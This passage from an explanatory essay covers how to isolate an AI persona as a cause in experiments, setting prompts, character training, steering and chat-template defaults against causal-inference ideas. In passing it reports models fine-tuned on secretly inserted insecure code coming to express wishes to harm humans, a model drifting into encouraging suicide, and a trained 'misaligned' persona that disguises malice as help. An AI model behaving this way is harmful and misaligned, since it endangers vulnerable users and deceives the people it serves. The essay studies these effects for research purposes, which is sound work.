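# Isolating persona as a causal variable in language model experiments

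## What is a persona in a language model, and what produces it?

A persona is the character that a language model speaks and acts as, including its self-description, traits and values. A language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next, and the same model can write as a patient tutor, a sarcastic comedian or a ship's captain. Chat products such as ChatGPT and Claude present a helpful AI character, the Assistant persona, unless someone requests another. Researchers want to know what a persona changes besides the tone of the answers, such as whether a warmer character gets more facts wrong. They usually compare a model that has the persona with one that supposedly lacks it, and attribute any difference to the persona.

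Suppose a researcher asks two copies of one model the same 500 medical questions. The first copy is given a paragraph describing Clara, a gentle companion who cares how people feel. The second is given only an instruction to answer the question. In this invented example, the first copy gets 18% of the questions wrong and the second gets 12% wrong. What caused the six-point gap?

Clara's prompt differs from the bare instruction in several ways, any of which could lead to a few more wrong answers. Warmth is the most obvious difference, but Clara's prompt also includes a name, is longer, and is mostly about feelings, while the bare instruction is only about the question. Even the name might matter, since *Principled Personas* (2025), a study of how role descriptions affect task performance, found that irrelevant details such as names or colours frequently made models do worse, including the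 largest ones.

The same difficulty arises in real experiments. In *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution*, Ji, Lee and colleagues (2026) collected tasks from logs of real conversations in which users had assigned the model a role, such as cardiologist, and wrote each task with and without the role. Both versions had the same explicit rules, such as a word limit or a list of forbidden words, and a program checked whether the answers followed them. Adding the role lowered accuracy on these rules by 17 to 30 percentage points in all eight models. It also raised a score for expert depth by 18 to 20 points in the four Qwen models but barely changed it in Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Llama 3.3 70B, so the persona had several different effects even within one study.

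On the first turn of each conversation, the two prompts differ only in the role, so any difference in the responses must come from assigning it. Later turns are harder to interpret, as Ji and colleagues acknowledge, because the simulated user writes its follow-up questions in reply to different answers. Even the first turn doesn't show why assigning a role matters. A model playing a cardiologist may write the way cardiologists write and neglect the formatting rule about commas, or any additional instruction might have competed with the formatting rules, even one that assigned no role.

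### From predicting text to answering questions

The plain copy in the Clara example is also less plain than it looks because of how developers build chat models. They first train a model to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of books, articles, code and web forums. This stage is called pre-training, and it produces a base model. Training adjusts the model's weights, the billions of stored numbers that determine how it turns the text it receives into a prediction.

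A base model continues documents, and an answer is only one possible continuation of a question. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026), a textbook on turning base models into assistants, gives the example of a base model that follows "What is the capital of France?" with a question about the capital of Germany, as lists of questions often do. When Lambert had Llama 3.1 405B Base complete a sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006, it produced George W. Bush's name and then continued with text about the governor of Florida, an internet gambling law and the 2009 calendar.

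Predicting text well also requires predicting how people behave. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) illustrates this with a short story in which Linda asks her former colleague David to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants. A plausible next sentence depends on what David wants and what Linda doesn't know. Something similar holds for a political speech or an argument on a web forum. On this account, a model that has become good at continuing all of these has learned to simulate many characters, though nobody set out to teach it any of them.

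Post-training is everything developers do to the weights after pretraining. Lambert divides it into three methods. Supervised fine-tuning continues training on example answers, which teaches the model the question-and-answer format. Preference fine-tuning trains the model on which of several answers people, or models standing in for them, rated higher, and it strongly influences style. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards rewards the model for correctly solving problems whose answers can be checked. "Fine-tuning" is also the general word for any further training of an existing model, usually on a much smaller and more specific set of texts, and "a fine-tune" is the resulting model.

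After all this, the model still continues a document, but the document is now a transcript with labelled turns. One label marks the user's messages and another marks the assistant's replies. The software ends the transcript where an assistant turn begins, so the most likely continuation is a reply. The transcript can open with a system prompt, a message that users normally do not see. Developers use it to supply the date, correct unwanted habits or request a character, such as Lambert's example of a friendly chatbot that always talks like a pirate. Clara's paragraph would also go in the system prompt.

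Character training is the part of post-training that shapes the personality, values and manner of the Assistant persona. Unlike a prompt that tells the model to act like a pirate, it changes the weights, so the character is there by default. Anthropic introduced it with its Claude 3 models. Companies disclose little about how they do it, and Lambert writes that as of 2026 outsiders do not know its core trade-offs.

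Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) published the first open version of character training in *Open Character Training*. They wrote about ten first-person statements for each of 11 characters, like "I am not afraid to gently tease". A larger model used the statements to answer a set of questions in character, and they trained a smaller model to prefer those answers to its own. They then trained the smaller model further on thousands of its own reflections on itself and conversations with itself. Before this training, Llama 3.1 8B answered a question about where to buy steroids with "I can't help with that." Afterwards, the sarcastic and caring versions both still refused, but the sarcastic one mocked the questioner's ambition to become the next Arnold Schwarzenegger, and the caring one gently suggested healthier approaches. The character changed only the manner of the answer here, but one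 example can't show that this always happens.

### The persona selection model

The idea that a chat model plays a character is several years old. Marks and colleagues, who work at Anthropic and claim no originality for it, gave it a name and a definite form in February 2026. Their persona selection model makes two claims:

1. During pre-training, a language model learns to simulate diverse personas, based on the real people, fictional characters and AI systems that appear in its training text.
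2. Post-training refines the model's picture of one particular persona, the Assistant, and people who use an AI assistant are primarily interacting with that persona.

Here, "the Assistant" means the character in the transcript, and "the AI assistant" means the whole deployed system, including its software and weights. Traits like patience or malice belong to the character, roughly as jealousy belongs to Othello and not to the printed page.

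This view helps explain some odd training results. A model fine-tuned to insert security holes into code without being asked can start expressing a wish to harm humans in conversations unrelated to code. The proposed explanation is that a person who sabotages code unasked is more likely to be malicious in general, so the training data are evidence about what sort of character the Assistant is. The broad change does not appear when the user's message in the training examples openly requests insecure code, although the code is essentially the same. In another experiment that Marks and colleagues cite, researchers trained a model on many paraphrases of the statement that an AI called Pangolin responds in German. The model then answered in German when playing Pangolin, even though it had seen no examples of Pangolin doing so.

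Marks and colleagues leave open how much of an assistant's behaviour the persona explains. They set out rival views of what might lie behind the character, from an alien agent that wears it as a mask to a neutral simulator with no aims of its own. They also concede that their evidence from inside the models may make the theory look stronger than it is, because structures left over from pre-training could be easier for researchers to interpret than new ones. Anthropic's *The persona selection model*, a short summary for general readers, adds that longer and heavier post-training may make future systems less persona-like. Marks and colleagues have not noticed the theory predicting less well after post-training grew in 2025, but they offer this only as an impression.

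The second claim matters most for the Clara experiment because, if it is even roughly right, the copy with the bare instruction also has a character.

### Context, weights and activations

A persona can come from the model's input text or from its weights, which stay the same from one conversation to the next. Researchers can also produce one by changing the model's activations, the temporary numbers it computes from its weights and each new input.

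The most familiar way to produce a persona is through text, which includes the conversation so far as well as the system prompt. Lambert describes work on Llama 3.3 70B in which a simulated user in emotional distress talked with the model over many turns. Nobody requested another character and the weights did not change, but the activations drifted steadily away from the region associated with the Assistant, and the model ended up encouraging thoughts of suicide.

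To find a persona direction, researchers have a model answer under prompts that bring out a trait and under prompts that suppress it, average the activations in each case, and subtract the second average from the first. Adding this direction to the activations while the model runs (steering) strengthens the trait, and subtracting it weakens the trait. Adding a little of the direction for "evil" makes the model's advice slightly less ethical, and adding a lot produces extreme and harmful content, even without a villain in the prompt or any retraining. Activations also shift along these directions when a system prompt, a few examples in the context or a round of fine-tuning changes the trait. Marks and colleagues take this as a sign that all these methods act on shared internal mechanisms.

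Deleting a prompt can leave behind what training under that prompt put into the weights, even though prompting and training act on shared machinery. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) documents an accidental test of this. ChatGPT offered a "Nerdy" personality, switched on by a system prompt, which accounted for 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of their mentions of goblins. OpenAI found that a reward meant to encourage the nerdy style had been favouring answers that mentioned goblins and gremlins. Training applied this reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present, but goblins also became more common without the prompt, by nearly the same relative proportion. OpenAI withdrew the personality in March 2026, and the next model, GPT-5.5, never offered it. Goblin mentions still went up again, because GPT-5.5's training had begun before anyone found the cause and its fine-tuning data contained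 many of the creatures. Mentioning goblins is a verbal habit and falls well short of a whole character, so the case doesn't show that every nerdy trait spread beyond the prompt.

Removing a persona from the weights is no easier. Li, Shi and colleagues (2026) write in *LLM Persona Unlearning* that post-training makes the Assistant the default persona without erasing the others, which a suitable prompt can still elicit. They tried to edit models so that even an explicit request for, say, an impolite character would fail. One standard method, applied to Llama 3.1 8B, made the model far worse at reproducing its earlier rude answers, but its score for having forgotten the rude persona rose only from 5.3 to 8.5 out of 100 because it gave new rude answers instead. Two other methods scored about 74 and 75, but only because they left hardly any coherent answers, with response quality of about 1 out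 of 100. A method that Li and colleagues designed for the purpose did much better, though it moderately reduced general ability. An experimenter who used such a model as the version without the persona would have to consider whether the lost ability, rather than the lost persona, explained the results.

### What the Clara experiment compares

Four terms from the study of cause and effect help describe these problems. The treatment is what the researcher deliberately varies, here whether the model gets Clara's paragraph or the bare instruction. The outcome is what the researcher then measures, here the share of medical questions the model gets wrong. A confounder is anything else that differs between the two copies and could itself change the error rate, such as the length of Clara's prompt. A control is a comparison condition that helps rule out a confounder as the explanation, such as a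 third copy given an equally long paragraph about a brisk, unsentimental Clara.

The choice of control can determine what researchers conclude caused a model's errors. In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) attributed their fine-tuned models' extra errors to warmth, partly because fine-tuning for a cold style did little harm. In *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026) found that even tone-neutral fine-tuning lowered reliability, and they attributed the decline to the mismatch between training data and test questions.

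However, none of these controls produces a copy of the model without a character. The bare instruction removes Clara from the context but doesn't change the post-trained weights, so the Assistant remains. Even if Clara's length, name and wording had no effect, the six points would still measure the difference between Clara and the Assistant, who may also be fairly warm.

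## What would it mean to change the persona and nothing else?

Whether only the persona changed between Clara and the Assistant depends on what counts as part of the persona. Researchers use the word for at least four things, and an experimenter can change one while barely changing the others.

### Four things called persona

The name and self-description (the model's statements about who or what it is) are the easiest parts of a persona to change. One line in the system prompt can change the name from Clara to Margaret. Self-description can also change without anyone asking for it. Marks and colleagues report that Claude Sonnet 4.5, while explaining why humans crave sugar, wrote about "our ancestors" and "our bodies". Another Claude model, running a vending machine business, told a customer it would deliver the goods in person, wearing a navy blue blazer and a red tie.

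Voice and traits are the character's manner, such as warmth, sarcasm or patience. Values and goals are what the character tries to achieve or refuses to do. They show mostly when two considerations conflict, such as when a patient would rather not hear the truth.

The internal representation is the pattern in the model's activations that tracks the character. Steering is meant to change this pattern, which can't be seen in a transcript. It also differs from the name, the voice and the values because it may produce them.

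All of these usually move together, which is why one word does for all of them. A few hard cases pull them apart.

Suppose an experimenter changes only the name in a prompt, from Clara to Margaret. This creates a new persona if "persona" means self-description; otherwise, the experimenter intends the persona to stay the same. But changing that one word may change more than one thing in the model, because names carry information. Lecture slides by Wasow and Sen (2025), *Race as a Bundle of Sticks*, list the surname Washington as about 90% Black and Yoder as about 98% white, and a language model has presumably learned many such associations.

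The steroid answers from Maiya and colleagues' models come close to differing only in tone, since the values behind them were apparently the same. But tone is hard to separate from content in longer answers, because reassurance adds text, and enough of it can soften a warning until the reader misses it.

A developer who wants a persona-free condition might forbid the model from writing "I" or mentioning itself. This removes the self-description and perhaps nothing else. When a patient asks about a drug, the model still has to choose which side effects to mention, how much to reassure the patient and whether to answer at all.

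The most awkward case is when a persona's values change but its voice doesn't. Suppose a developer keeps Clara's gentle manner but trains her to steer patients toward one company's drugs. Raters would find both versions equally warm, so a study that measured persona by voice would detect no change, even though most people would say that the important thing about Clara had changed completely. Self-description is no safer as a measure, since there is evidence that a model's claims about its identity may not match its behaviour.

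### Nobody assigns a persona directly

For the philosopher Woodward (2007), X is a total cause of Y if some intervention on X, and on no other variable, would change Y. Experimenters cannot intervene on a persona alone. They can write text, choose training data or add numbers to activations, but these methods may not change the persona, and they may change other things too.

Statisticians and philosophers call an intervention fat-handed when it moves several causes at once. Scheines explains in *The Similarity of Causal Inference in Experimental and Non-Experimental Studies* that researchers may be able to correct for this if the unwanted effect on the outcome passes through something they have measured, but not if the intervention acts on the outcome directly.

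Suppose Clara's prompt leads to longer answers, and longer answers contain more mistakes. The researcher could compare only answers of similar length. This works if the wording of the prompt caused the extra length. But if warm characters talk more, length is one of the ways warmth causes mistakes, and correcting for it removes part of the effect the researcher wanted to measure. And if the extra paragraph distracts the model from the question in some way that nobody measured, the researcher can't correct for it.

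Scheines's ideal intervention also determines the treatment completely and overrides whatever influenced it before. Clara's prompt doesn't meet this requirement either, because the trained Assistant still influences what Clara is like.

A different problem arises when the persona can come about in several ways. VanderWeele and Hernan (2011), in *Causal inference under multiple versions of treatment*, use the example of surgery, which is not one treatment if some surgeons are better than others. They write Y(a, k) for the outcome when a patient gets version k of treatment a, so Y(1, 2) is how the patient would fare if surgeon 2 operated. If every version would lead to the same outcome, researchers can speak of "the effect of surgery" without specifying the surgeon. If not, they can estimate the effect of one surgeon, or an average over the surgeons patients actually get, which is useful to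 a patient who can't choose a surgeon.

A warm persona also has versions, because it can be produced by different prompt wordings, examples in context, fine-tuning or steering. A company about to deploy one prompt needs to know the effect of that prompt, and an average over fifty other wordings could mislead it. VanderWeele and Hernan add that versions may be interchangeable for one outcome but not for another. For example, two Clara prompts could get the same warmth ratings but produce quite different numbers of medical errors.

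In *Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations*, Spirtes and Scheines imagine researchers who want to know how total cholesterol affects the heart but don't know that there are two kinds. In their invented numbers, a medium total carries a 10% risk of heart disease if HDL is high and LDL is low, but an 80% risk if HDL is low and LDL is high. The result of a randomised trial would depend on which mix its drug happened to produce, and the researchers couldn't tell from the trial that another drug could have given the other result. A persona rating such as "warmth: 7 out of 10" may also combine traits that have different effects.

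### What the model infers from a persona

Changing even one word of a prompt can change more than its author intended, because readers fill in what the text leaves out. Political scientists have studied this in people. In *Information Equivalence in Survey Experiments*, Dafoe, Zhang and Caughey (2018) gave 3,080 Americans a scenario about a country that was developing nuclear weapons. Some read that the country was a democracy, and others that it was not. All of them reported whether they would support using force against it. The researchers also asked them about ten background features of the country as it had been ten years earlier, such as its region, wealth, religion and oil reserves.

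In the basic version of the survey, the word "democracy" shifted respondents' beliefs about all ten. They pictured a richer, whiter, more Christian country that traded with the United States. If they were then less willing to attack it, that could have been because it was a democracy or because of the other traits they imagined.

Dafoe and colleagues call the missing condition information equivalence. Let Z be the version of the text that respondent i reads, and B_i(Z) the respondent's beliefs about background features after reading it. Information equivalence requires B_i(Z = 1) = B_i(Z = 0) for every respondent, so that the text changes beliefs about the feature under study without changing background beliefs. Random assignment doesn't guarantee this, because it only determines who reads which text.

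They tried three remedies:

- Telling respondents that the situation was general, and not about a specific country, did almost nothing.
- Specifying details such as trade and alliances reduced the differences on those details and on closely related ones, but not on the rest.
- Building an accident into the story worked best. In this version a gunman shot the president of a fragile democracy. The president either survived, and so did the democracy, or died, and the army took over.

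All three vignettes still led to the same broad conclusion, that people are less willing to attack a democracy. When information equivalence fails, a result is hard to interpret but not necessarily wrong.

Language models fill in gaps too. Lin, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Intervention*, studied models that play human users in simulated experiments. In their example, a model plays a 30-year-old man who talks to one of two health coaches. If the coach is technical, the model may start to play a serious athlete, and if the coach speaks in general terms, it may play someone less active. The two simulated men start from the same description but are effectively different people by the time they rate their coaches. Lin and colleagues found such shifts in several major families of models.

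Lin and colleagues ask the simulated user about something that the coach could not have changed, such as his race, and compare the answers between conditions. An experimenter could easily run the same test on Clara and the Assistant by asking for their age, nationality or education and checking whether a paragraph about kindness had changed any of the answers. Specifying more of the character in advance can reduce the bias, but Lin and colleagues found that this depended on choosing attributes relevant to the experiment. Less relevant attributes helped inconsistently and sometimes made the bias worse.

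The same thing happens in training, as it did with the insecure code. In another case Marks and colleagues cite, a model trained to use archaic bird names then gave the number of U.S. states as 38, as if it were still the nineteenth century.

### Three effects that share a name

Even if an experimenter has dealt with all of this as well as anyone can, "the effect of the Clara persona" could still refer to at least three estimands. An estimand is the exact quantity that an experiment is meant to estimate. Write Y(w, p) for the share of medical questions that a model with weights w gets wrong under prompt p. Let b be the bare instruction, c be Clara's paragraph, and E be an average over many questions and repeated answers.

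The prompt effect is what Clara's paragraph does to one existing model with weights w₀:

E[Y(w₀, c)] − E[Y(w₀, b)]

The training effect is what comes of having trained the character. Let W(1) be the weights after training on Clara's answers, and W(0) the weights after the same procedure on answers without her character. Both models get the bare instruction:

E[Y(W(1), b)] − E[Y(W(0), b)]

Here the average also runs over repeated training runs, since running the same training twice gives somewhat different weights.

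The mediated effect is the part of the training effect that passes through the persona representation. Mediation means that one thing affects another by way of a third. Let M(0) be the state that the representation would have had without Clara's training. The mediated effect compares the Clara-trained model as it is with the same model after someone has set its representation back to M(0):

E[Y(W(1), b)] − E[Y(W(1), b, M(0))]

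Dividing this by the training effect gives the share that passes through the persona.

These quantities can differ in size and even in sign, as the following invented results show.

| Model and condition | Questions wrong |
|---|---|
| Existing model, bare instruction | 12% |
| Existing model, Clara's prompt | 18% |
| Trained without Clara's character, bare instruction | 12% |
| Trained as Clara, bare instruction | 9% |
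| Trained as Clara, representation set back | 7% |

The prompt effect is +6 points of error, the training effect is −3 and the mediated effect is +2. These results are compatible. Perhaps the people who wrote Clara's training answers also checked the medical facts more carefully, and the better facts removed five points of error while the warm character added two, for a net improvement of three. One researcher could truthfully report that the Clara persona makes the model less accurate, and another that training the persona into the model makes it more accurate.

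The "share" in this example is 2 divided by −3, or about −67%, which makes no sense as a share. When two routes work in opposite directions, the effect of each is clearer when reported in points. The answer may also depend on which model the researcher alters. If warmth increases error more in a model that knows less medicine, inserting Clara's representation into the model trained without her might add three points of error instead of two.

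Mediation is hard to study in people. Moreno-Betancur (2020) notes that effects defined this way refer to interventions nobody could perform unless the treatment splits into components that each act by a separate route, and that researchers can rarely justify assuming such a split. Acharya, Blackwell and Sen (2018), in *Analyzing Causal Mechanisms in Survey Experiments*, propose the more modest approach of giving or withholding information about the mediator and estimating how much of the effect remains. With a language model, unlike with people, researchers can overwrite activations while the model runs. To use this as a test of mediation, they have to establish whether it changes the persona and nothing else.

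### When the outcome is part of the character

Suppose Clara's description includes the sentence "She never helps anyone obtain steroids." A researcher adds the description, finds that the model refuses more requests for steroids, and concludes that personas affect refusal. This reasoning is nearly circular, because the researcher defined Clara partly by her refusal to help with steroids. The result does show that the model follows descriptions, which it might not have done, but it is no evidence that the rest of Clara's character affects refusals.

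Steering the model's internal representation doesn't avoid this problem. If a researcher derives a persona direction from the contrast between refusals and compliant answers, steering along it would probably change refusals too.

In *What Is Perceived When Race Is Perceived and Why It Matters*, Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024) argue that before discrimination researchers estimate the effect of a perceived race, they must decide which other perceptions are part of it and which are separate. Perceptions that are part of the treatment should vary with it, while the rest stay fixed. Statisticians call it a "bad control" when a researcher mistakenly holds part of the treatment fixed. Researchers face the same choice with Clara. Keeping refusals equal between conditions is sensible in a study of her voice but a mistake in a study of her values.

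The best way to keep the outcome separate from the persona is to describe the persona without mentioning the outcome. Warmth and medical errors are easy to separate, since "gentle" doesn't imply getting a dose wrong. Warmth is harder to separate from agreeing with a patient's false belief, because some people would count that as part of being warm. Researchers can settle much of this problem by writing down before the experiment what they count as part of the persona.

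### Is a persona one cause or a bundle?

A more serious objection is that "persona" doesn't name any single thing that could have an effect. Social scientists have argued about race in these terms for decades. Wasow and Sen's slides quote a slogan from Holland (1986), "No causation without manipulation", but nobody can randomly assign a person's race. In *Causal Effects of Perceived Immutable Characteristics*, Greiner and Rubin (2011) responded by studying the perception of race, which an experimenter can manipulate by changing the name on an application.

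Sen and Wasow (2016), in *Race as a 'Bundle of Sticks'*, went further and proposed treating race as a set of many elements, some of which researchers can vary or observe varying. They recommend either exposing people to a racial cue, such as a name, or studying differences in one element, such as skin tone, within a single group. The slides also give a reason to expect answers to differ by place: skin tone explains more economic variation than ethnoracial categories do in Haiti, while the categories play a larger role in Guatemala.

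Both designs also work for personas. An experimenter can use Clara's name alone as a cue, or keep the name and vary only her tone. Better still, they can cross two names with two tones and two sets of values, run all eight combinations, and estimate each component's effect and whether it depends on the others. This is far easier with models than with people, because every condition can start from an identical copy of the weights.

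Pepinsky (2014), in *When Your Epistemology Won't Cooperate with Reality*, endorsed Sen and Wasow's response to the objection but suspected that it changes what is being studied. He suggested that researchers manipulate the conditions in which people encounter race, rather than race itself or the elements that make it up. A prompt containing the word "warm" has the same limitation, because it changes the model's input and leaves the model to infer what sort of character fits.

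Specifying one trait of a person also tends to change what people assume about that person's other traits. Dafoe and colleagues repeated a study in which Americans judged welfare applicants with names such as Emily or Latoya. Adding an assessment of the applicant's quality as a worker reduced the differences between names in what respondents assumed about work history and criminal convictions. Differences remained in what they assumed about childhood poverty and the likelihood of having another child.

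Hu and Kohler-Hausmann think the problem goes deeper than leftover associations. They argue that perceiving race and perceiving other relevant features are often "co-constituted", meaning that each is partly made up of the other, and that trying to separate their effects is therefore misguided. Some of this seems right for personas. One can write a prompt for a caring nurse who is indifferent to her patients' distress, but the result will probably be a different character, quite possibly a sinister one, rather than the same nurse with one trait removed.

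However, a bundle can behave like a single cause of a particular outcome, and the cholesterol example suggests checking whether different ways of changing the bundle lead to the same result. Spirtes and Scheines give a second set of invented numbers, in which either way of reaching a medium total leads to the same 30% risk of heart disease. With those numbers, "total cholesterol affects heart disease" is a sound causal claim, although the effect of total cholesterol on other diseases still depends on how someone changes it.

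An experimenter could try the same with warmth, producing equally warm characters through several prompts, in-context examples and fine-tuning. If medical errors rise by about four points every time, the experimenter can reasonably say that warmth causes errors. If they rise by ten points with one method and not at all with another, warmth has no single effect, and the experimenter should report the result for each method.

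## What remains when the persona is taken out of the prompt?

The easiest way to make a persona-free condition is to delete Clara's paragraph and send only the medical question, but much of the character remains. The software still wraps the question in a transcript and may insert a description of the assistant that the researcher never sees, and the weights still contain whatever post-training put there.

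### What the software adds

A chat template is the code that turns a list of messages into a labelled transcript. Because of it, even a question sent on its own reaches the model as a request to write the next turn of someone labelled "assistant".

Some templates add a system message as well as labels. If the researcher supplies no system message to Qwen2.5, an open model from Alibaba, the template inserts this one: "You are Qwen, created by Alibaba Cloud. You are a helpful assistant." According to Hugging Face's *The 4 Things Qwen-3's Chat Template Teaches Us*, such defaults are common because they help models answer questions like "Who are you?" In a copy of the template's code on Hugging Face, a system message from the researcher replaces the default instead of adding to it.

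A researcher who ran the Clara experiment on Qwen2.5 and omitted the system message from the control would therefore be comparing Clara with Qwen, a helpful assistant with a name and a maker. Supplying a blank system message would create a different control, because the template would then write an empty system turn instead of the default. The researcher could report either control as "no system prompt".

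The default can also contain instructions unrelated to character. The default for QwQ, a reasoning model from the same family, once stated the model's identity and instructed it to "think step-by-step". In *Remove CoT prompt from chat template*, the contributor SumanthRH proposed deleting the instruction because it conflicted with simple tests in which the user wants only the final answer. Anyone who had given that version of QwQ a persona would have unknowingly removed the instruction to think step-by-step, and might have blamed the persona for the extra mistakes.

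This confounder is easy to eliminate with an open model. The researcher can print the exact text that reaches the model in each condition and supply a system message in all of them. *Templates for Chat Models* describes a switch in older versions of Hugging Face's software that turned the default off. With a commercial model, the researcher may be unable to see what the company adds to the prompt.

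Removing the default system message doesn't remove the model's identity. Qwen models have had none since Qwen3, according to their documentation, but Hugging Face notes that Qwen3 still correctly names its creator when asked.

### "You are a tool with no personality"

A researcher may therefore try to remove the character with an instruction such as "You are a tool with no personality," but this might assign another persona instead of removing one.

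There is a reasonable case that taking the persona out of the prompt does remove a persona. The model may stop saying "I", making jokes and reassuring people, and if "persona" means voice or self-description, less of it is left. A hospital choosing between Clara and a plain reference tool also needs to compare the model with and without the persona prompt, even if a philosopher would say the second condition still has a persona.

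But the sentence has the same form as "You are a cardiologist", and the model presumably treats it the same way, by working out what such a speaker would write. Its training text includes many impersonal speakers, such as instruction manuals, tax forms and ships' computers, some of which are sinister. The tool would still have something like values even if it had almost no voice, as would a model that is forbidden to write "I".

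The second argument seems stronger, partly because the first works only for a narrow meaning of "persona". But researchers can test whether an instruction removes the character. If it does, models with different trained characters should behave alike when they receive it, at least where only their characters had made them differ.

Models differ before anyone assigns them a persona. Maiya and colleagues told three chat models to answer with one of two traits, such as "pedantic" or "supportive", without revealing which they had chosen. Another model then guessed the trait from the answer. They repeated this 25,000 times with pairs from a list of about 150 traits, then ranked the traits for each model by how often it chose them. Qwen 2.5 7B leaned towards methodical and formal, Llama 3.1 8B towards colloquial, and Gemma 3 4B towards excitable, enthusiastic and anxious. The average correlation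 between the models' rankings was only 0.44, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Clara's prompt would probably be a bigger change for the formal Qwen than for the excitable Gemma, so adding Clara is a different treatment in each model.

### A character trained to be the default

Maiya and colleagues also ran something close to the test just described. They trained 11 personas into each of the three models: sarcastic, humorous, remorseful, nonchalant, impulsive, sycophantic, mathematical, poetic, loving, "flourishing" (candid and devoted to humanity's good) and "misaligned" (disguising malice as help).

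The training followed the steps outlined earlier. GLM 4.5 Air, the larger model, wrote the preferred answers with the persona's constitution, the list of first-person statements, in its system prompt. The training examples left out this system prompt, so the small model learned to answer in character without it. The self-generated text consisted of 10,000 reflections, such as diary entries and letters to a former self, and 2,000 ten-turn conversations. One biography written by the nonchalant Llama expanded its name to "Low-key Language Assistant Meta AI".

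To test whether the personas would persist when the model was told to drop them, Maiya and colleagues produced each persona in three ways: by this training, by putting the constitution in a system prompt, and by steering. They collected answers to 500 questions, then asked the questions again with one of eight instructions added, such as "DO NOT ROLE-PLAY. Respond naturally only" or a request to try very hard to respond neutrally. They used a separate classifier, trained on ordinary in-character answers, to identify which of the 11 personas had produced each answer.

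Prompted personas often became a generic helpful assistant. Steered personas held up much better in Llama and Gemma but poorly in Qwen. Trained personas held up best on average, and adding a stage of training on self-generated text made them more robust than preference training alone.

That stage also helped in a second test. The original model answered a question as its usual self, and the trained model then had to continue the conversation after the user said "Tell me more." The table gives the classifier's F1 score, which combines the share of a persona's cases it finds with the share of its identifications that are correct, on a scale from 0 to 1.

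| Training | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference training only | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.84 |
| Preference training and self-generated text | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.95 |

These results are good evidence that a trained character can remain after a prompt meant to remove it. They are weaker evidence that the trained models resist instructions. One of the eight instructions is to respond only "in a way that feels most like you", and a model trained to be sarcastic by default arguably obeys it by being sarcastic. Another is to ignore previous stylistic instructions, but the trained model never received any. The request for neutrality is a fairer test, but Maiya and colleagues average the results over all eight. The classifier also had no option for "none of these", so it had to assign even a bland answer to a persona.

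A more serious problem for studying persona effects with these models is that the preferred answers came from GLM and the rejected ones from the small model. Training therefore rewarded whatever distinguished GLM's answers, which could include length, formatting, vocabulary and knowledge as well as character. This probably matters little for the classifier, since all 11 personas had the same teacher and couldn't be told apart by GLM's habits alone. It matters much more when comparing a trained model with the original. For instance, after training on the loving persona, the correlation between the three models' trait rankings rose from 0.44 to 0.87, which may be due to the shared constitution, the shared teacher or both.

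The ability tests also suggest that training changed more than character. Maiya and colleagues ran three of the personas through five standard benchmarks and concluded that only the misaligned one lost notable ability. Its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 67.4% to 53.9% in Llama, partly because its constitution calls for misleading answers. But Qwen's score on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats popular misconceptions, also fell from 54.7% to about 48% with the flourishing persona and 47% with the loving one. On WinoGrande, a test of working out what pronouns refer to, Qwen's score rose from 59.5% to about 70% with both of these personas and to 67% with the misaligned one. Because such different personas all raised the score, something in the shared training procedure is a likelier cause than the personas themselves.

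### What else a persona prompt changes

Adding a persona to a prompt is simpler than training one, but it changes the prompt's length and wording, and it may also change what the model infers about the situation. A gentle companion persona suggests that the user is a worried person at home, while a question without a persona could come from a nurse checking a dose. A good answer to the nurse could leave out warnings that the worried person needs.

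In their experiments with simulated users, Lin and colleagues treat this kind of inference as confounding. Let L be the attributes that the prompt states, such as age and sex, X the user's full set of attributes, including all those the prompt leaves open, and A the condition. In a trial with people, random assignment ensures that, apart from chance,

P(X | A = 1, L) = P(X | A = 0, L)

so both groups contain the same sorts of people. With simulated users the equality can fail, as in the example of the two health coaches, because the model fills in the missing attributes after reading about the condition. Lin and colleagues call this user drift, and they argue that such an experiment should count as an observational study unless there is evidence otherwise.

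To measure drift, they calculated the total variation distance between the two conditions for each question about something the treatment could not have changed. This is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two conditions' answer probabilities. If 40% of simulated users are citizens in one condition and 60% in the other, the distance is 0.2. The distance is 0 when the answers are distributed identically and 1 when they don't overlap.

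For most models, Lin and colleagues simulated 100 users, with ages and sexes taken from real datasets, and ran each 30 times in both conditions. In one experiment, the users read a leading statement before a political survey question. In two others, they talked with an AI agent that praised or criticised a book or a film. In many of the models, the users' supposedly fixed attributes shifted with the condition. Two smaller, older models showed very little drift in the film experiment. Lin and colleagues think this may be because those models are worse at inferring what a prompt leaves unsaid, in which case the problem will get worse as models improve.

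Fixing more of each user's attributes in advance also changed the measured treatment effect, which stabilized after several rounds of additions. This suggests that drift had distorted the first estimates, though a stable estimate can still be wrong.

The same check must be adapted for Clara, because her own age might count as part of her persona, so a change in it would prove little. The researcher would learn more by having the model guess the user's age, occupation and reason for asking, and comparing the guesses between conditions. Sampling error alone keeps the distance between the two sets of guesses above zero, so the researcher should also compare two batches from the same condition to see how large a distance chance produces.

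### One attribute, six cues

Even when a persona consists of a single attribute, the result can depend on how the model learns about it. Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues (2026), in *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results*, gave seven chat models information about the user's gender, race or age. Here, the persona belongs to the person asking, and the model remains the Assistant. They conveyed each attribute in six ways:

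- a typical name, in the system prompt or in the user's message
- an explicit statement such as "I am" followed by the attribute, in either of the same two places
- an earlier conversation, written by a real person with that attribute or by a language model imitating one

The models then answered 1,666 questions on topics like health, legal advice, salaries and who was at fault in a personal dispute. Weeber and colleagues used five names or conversations per persona and five wordings for the cues that needed a sentence. Altogether, they collected more than ten million answers.

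At first sight the cues look interchangeable, since the correlations between their results ranged from 0.91 to 0.96. However, a correlation across so many questions can be high simply because some questions get a "yes" whoever is asking. The differences between groups, which are what a study of bias is about, varied greatly with the cue. Weeber and colleagues tested for them in 24 combinations of a task with an attribute:

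| How the model learned the attribute | Combinations with a significant difference between groups |
|---|---|
| Name in the system prompt | 1 of 24 |
| Real person's earlier conversation | 9 of 24 |
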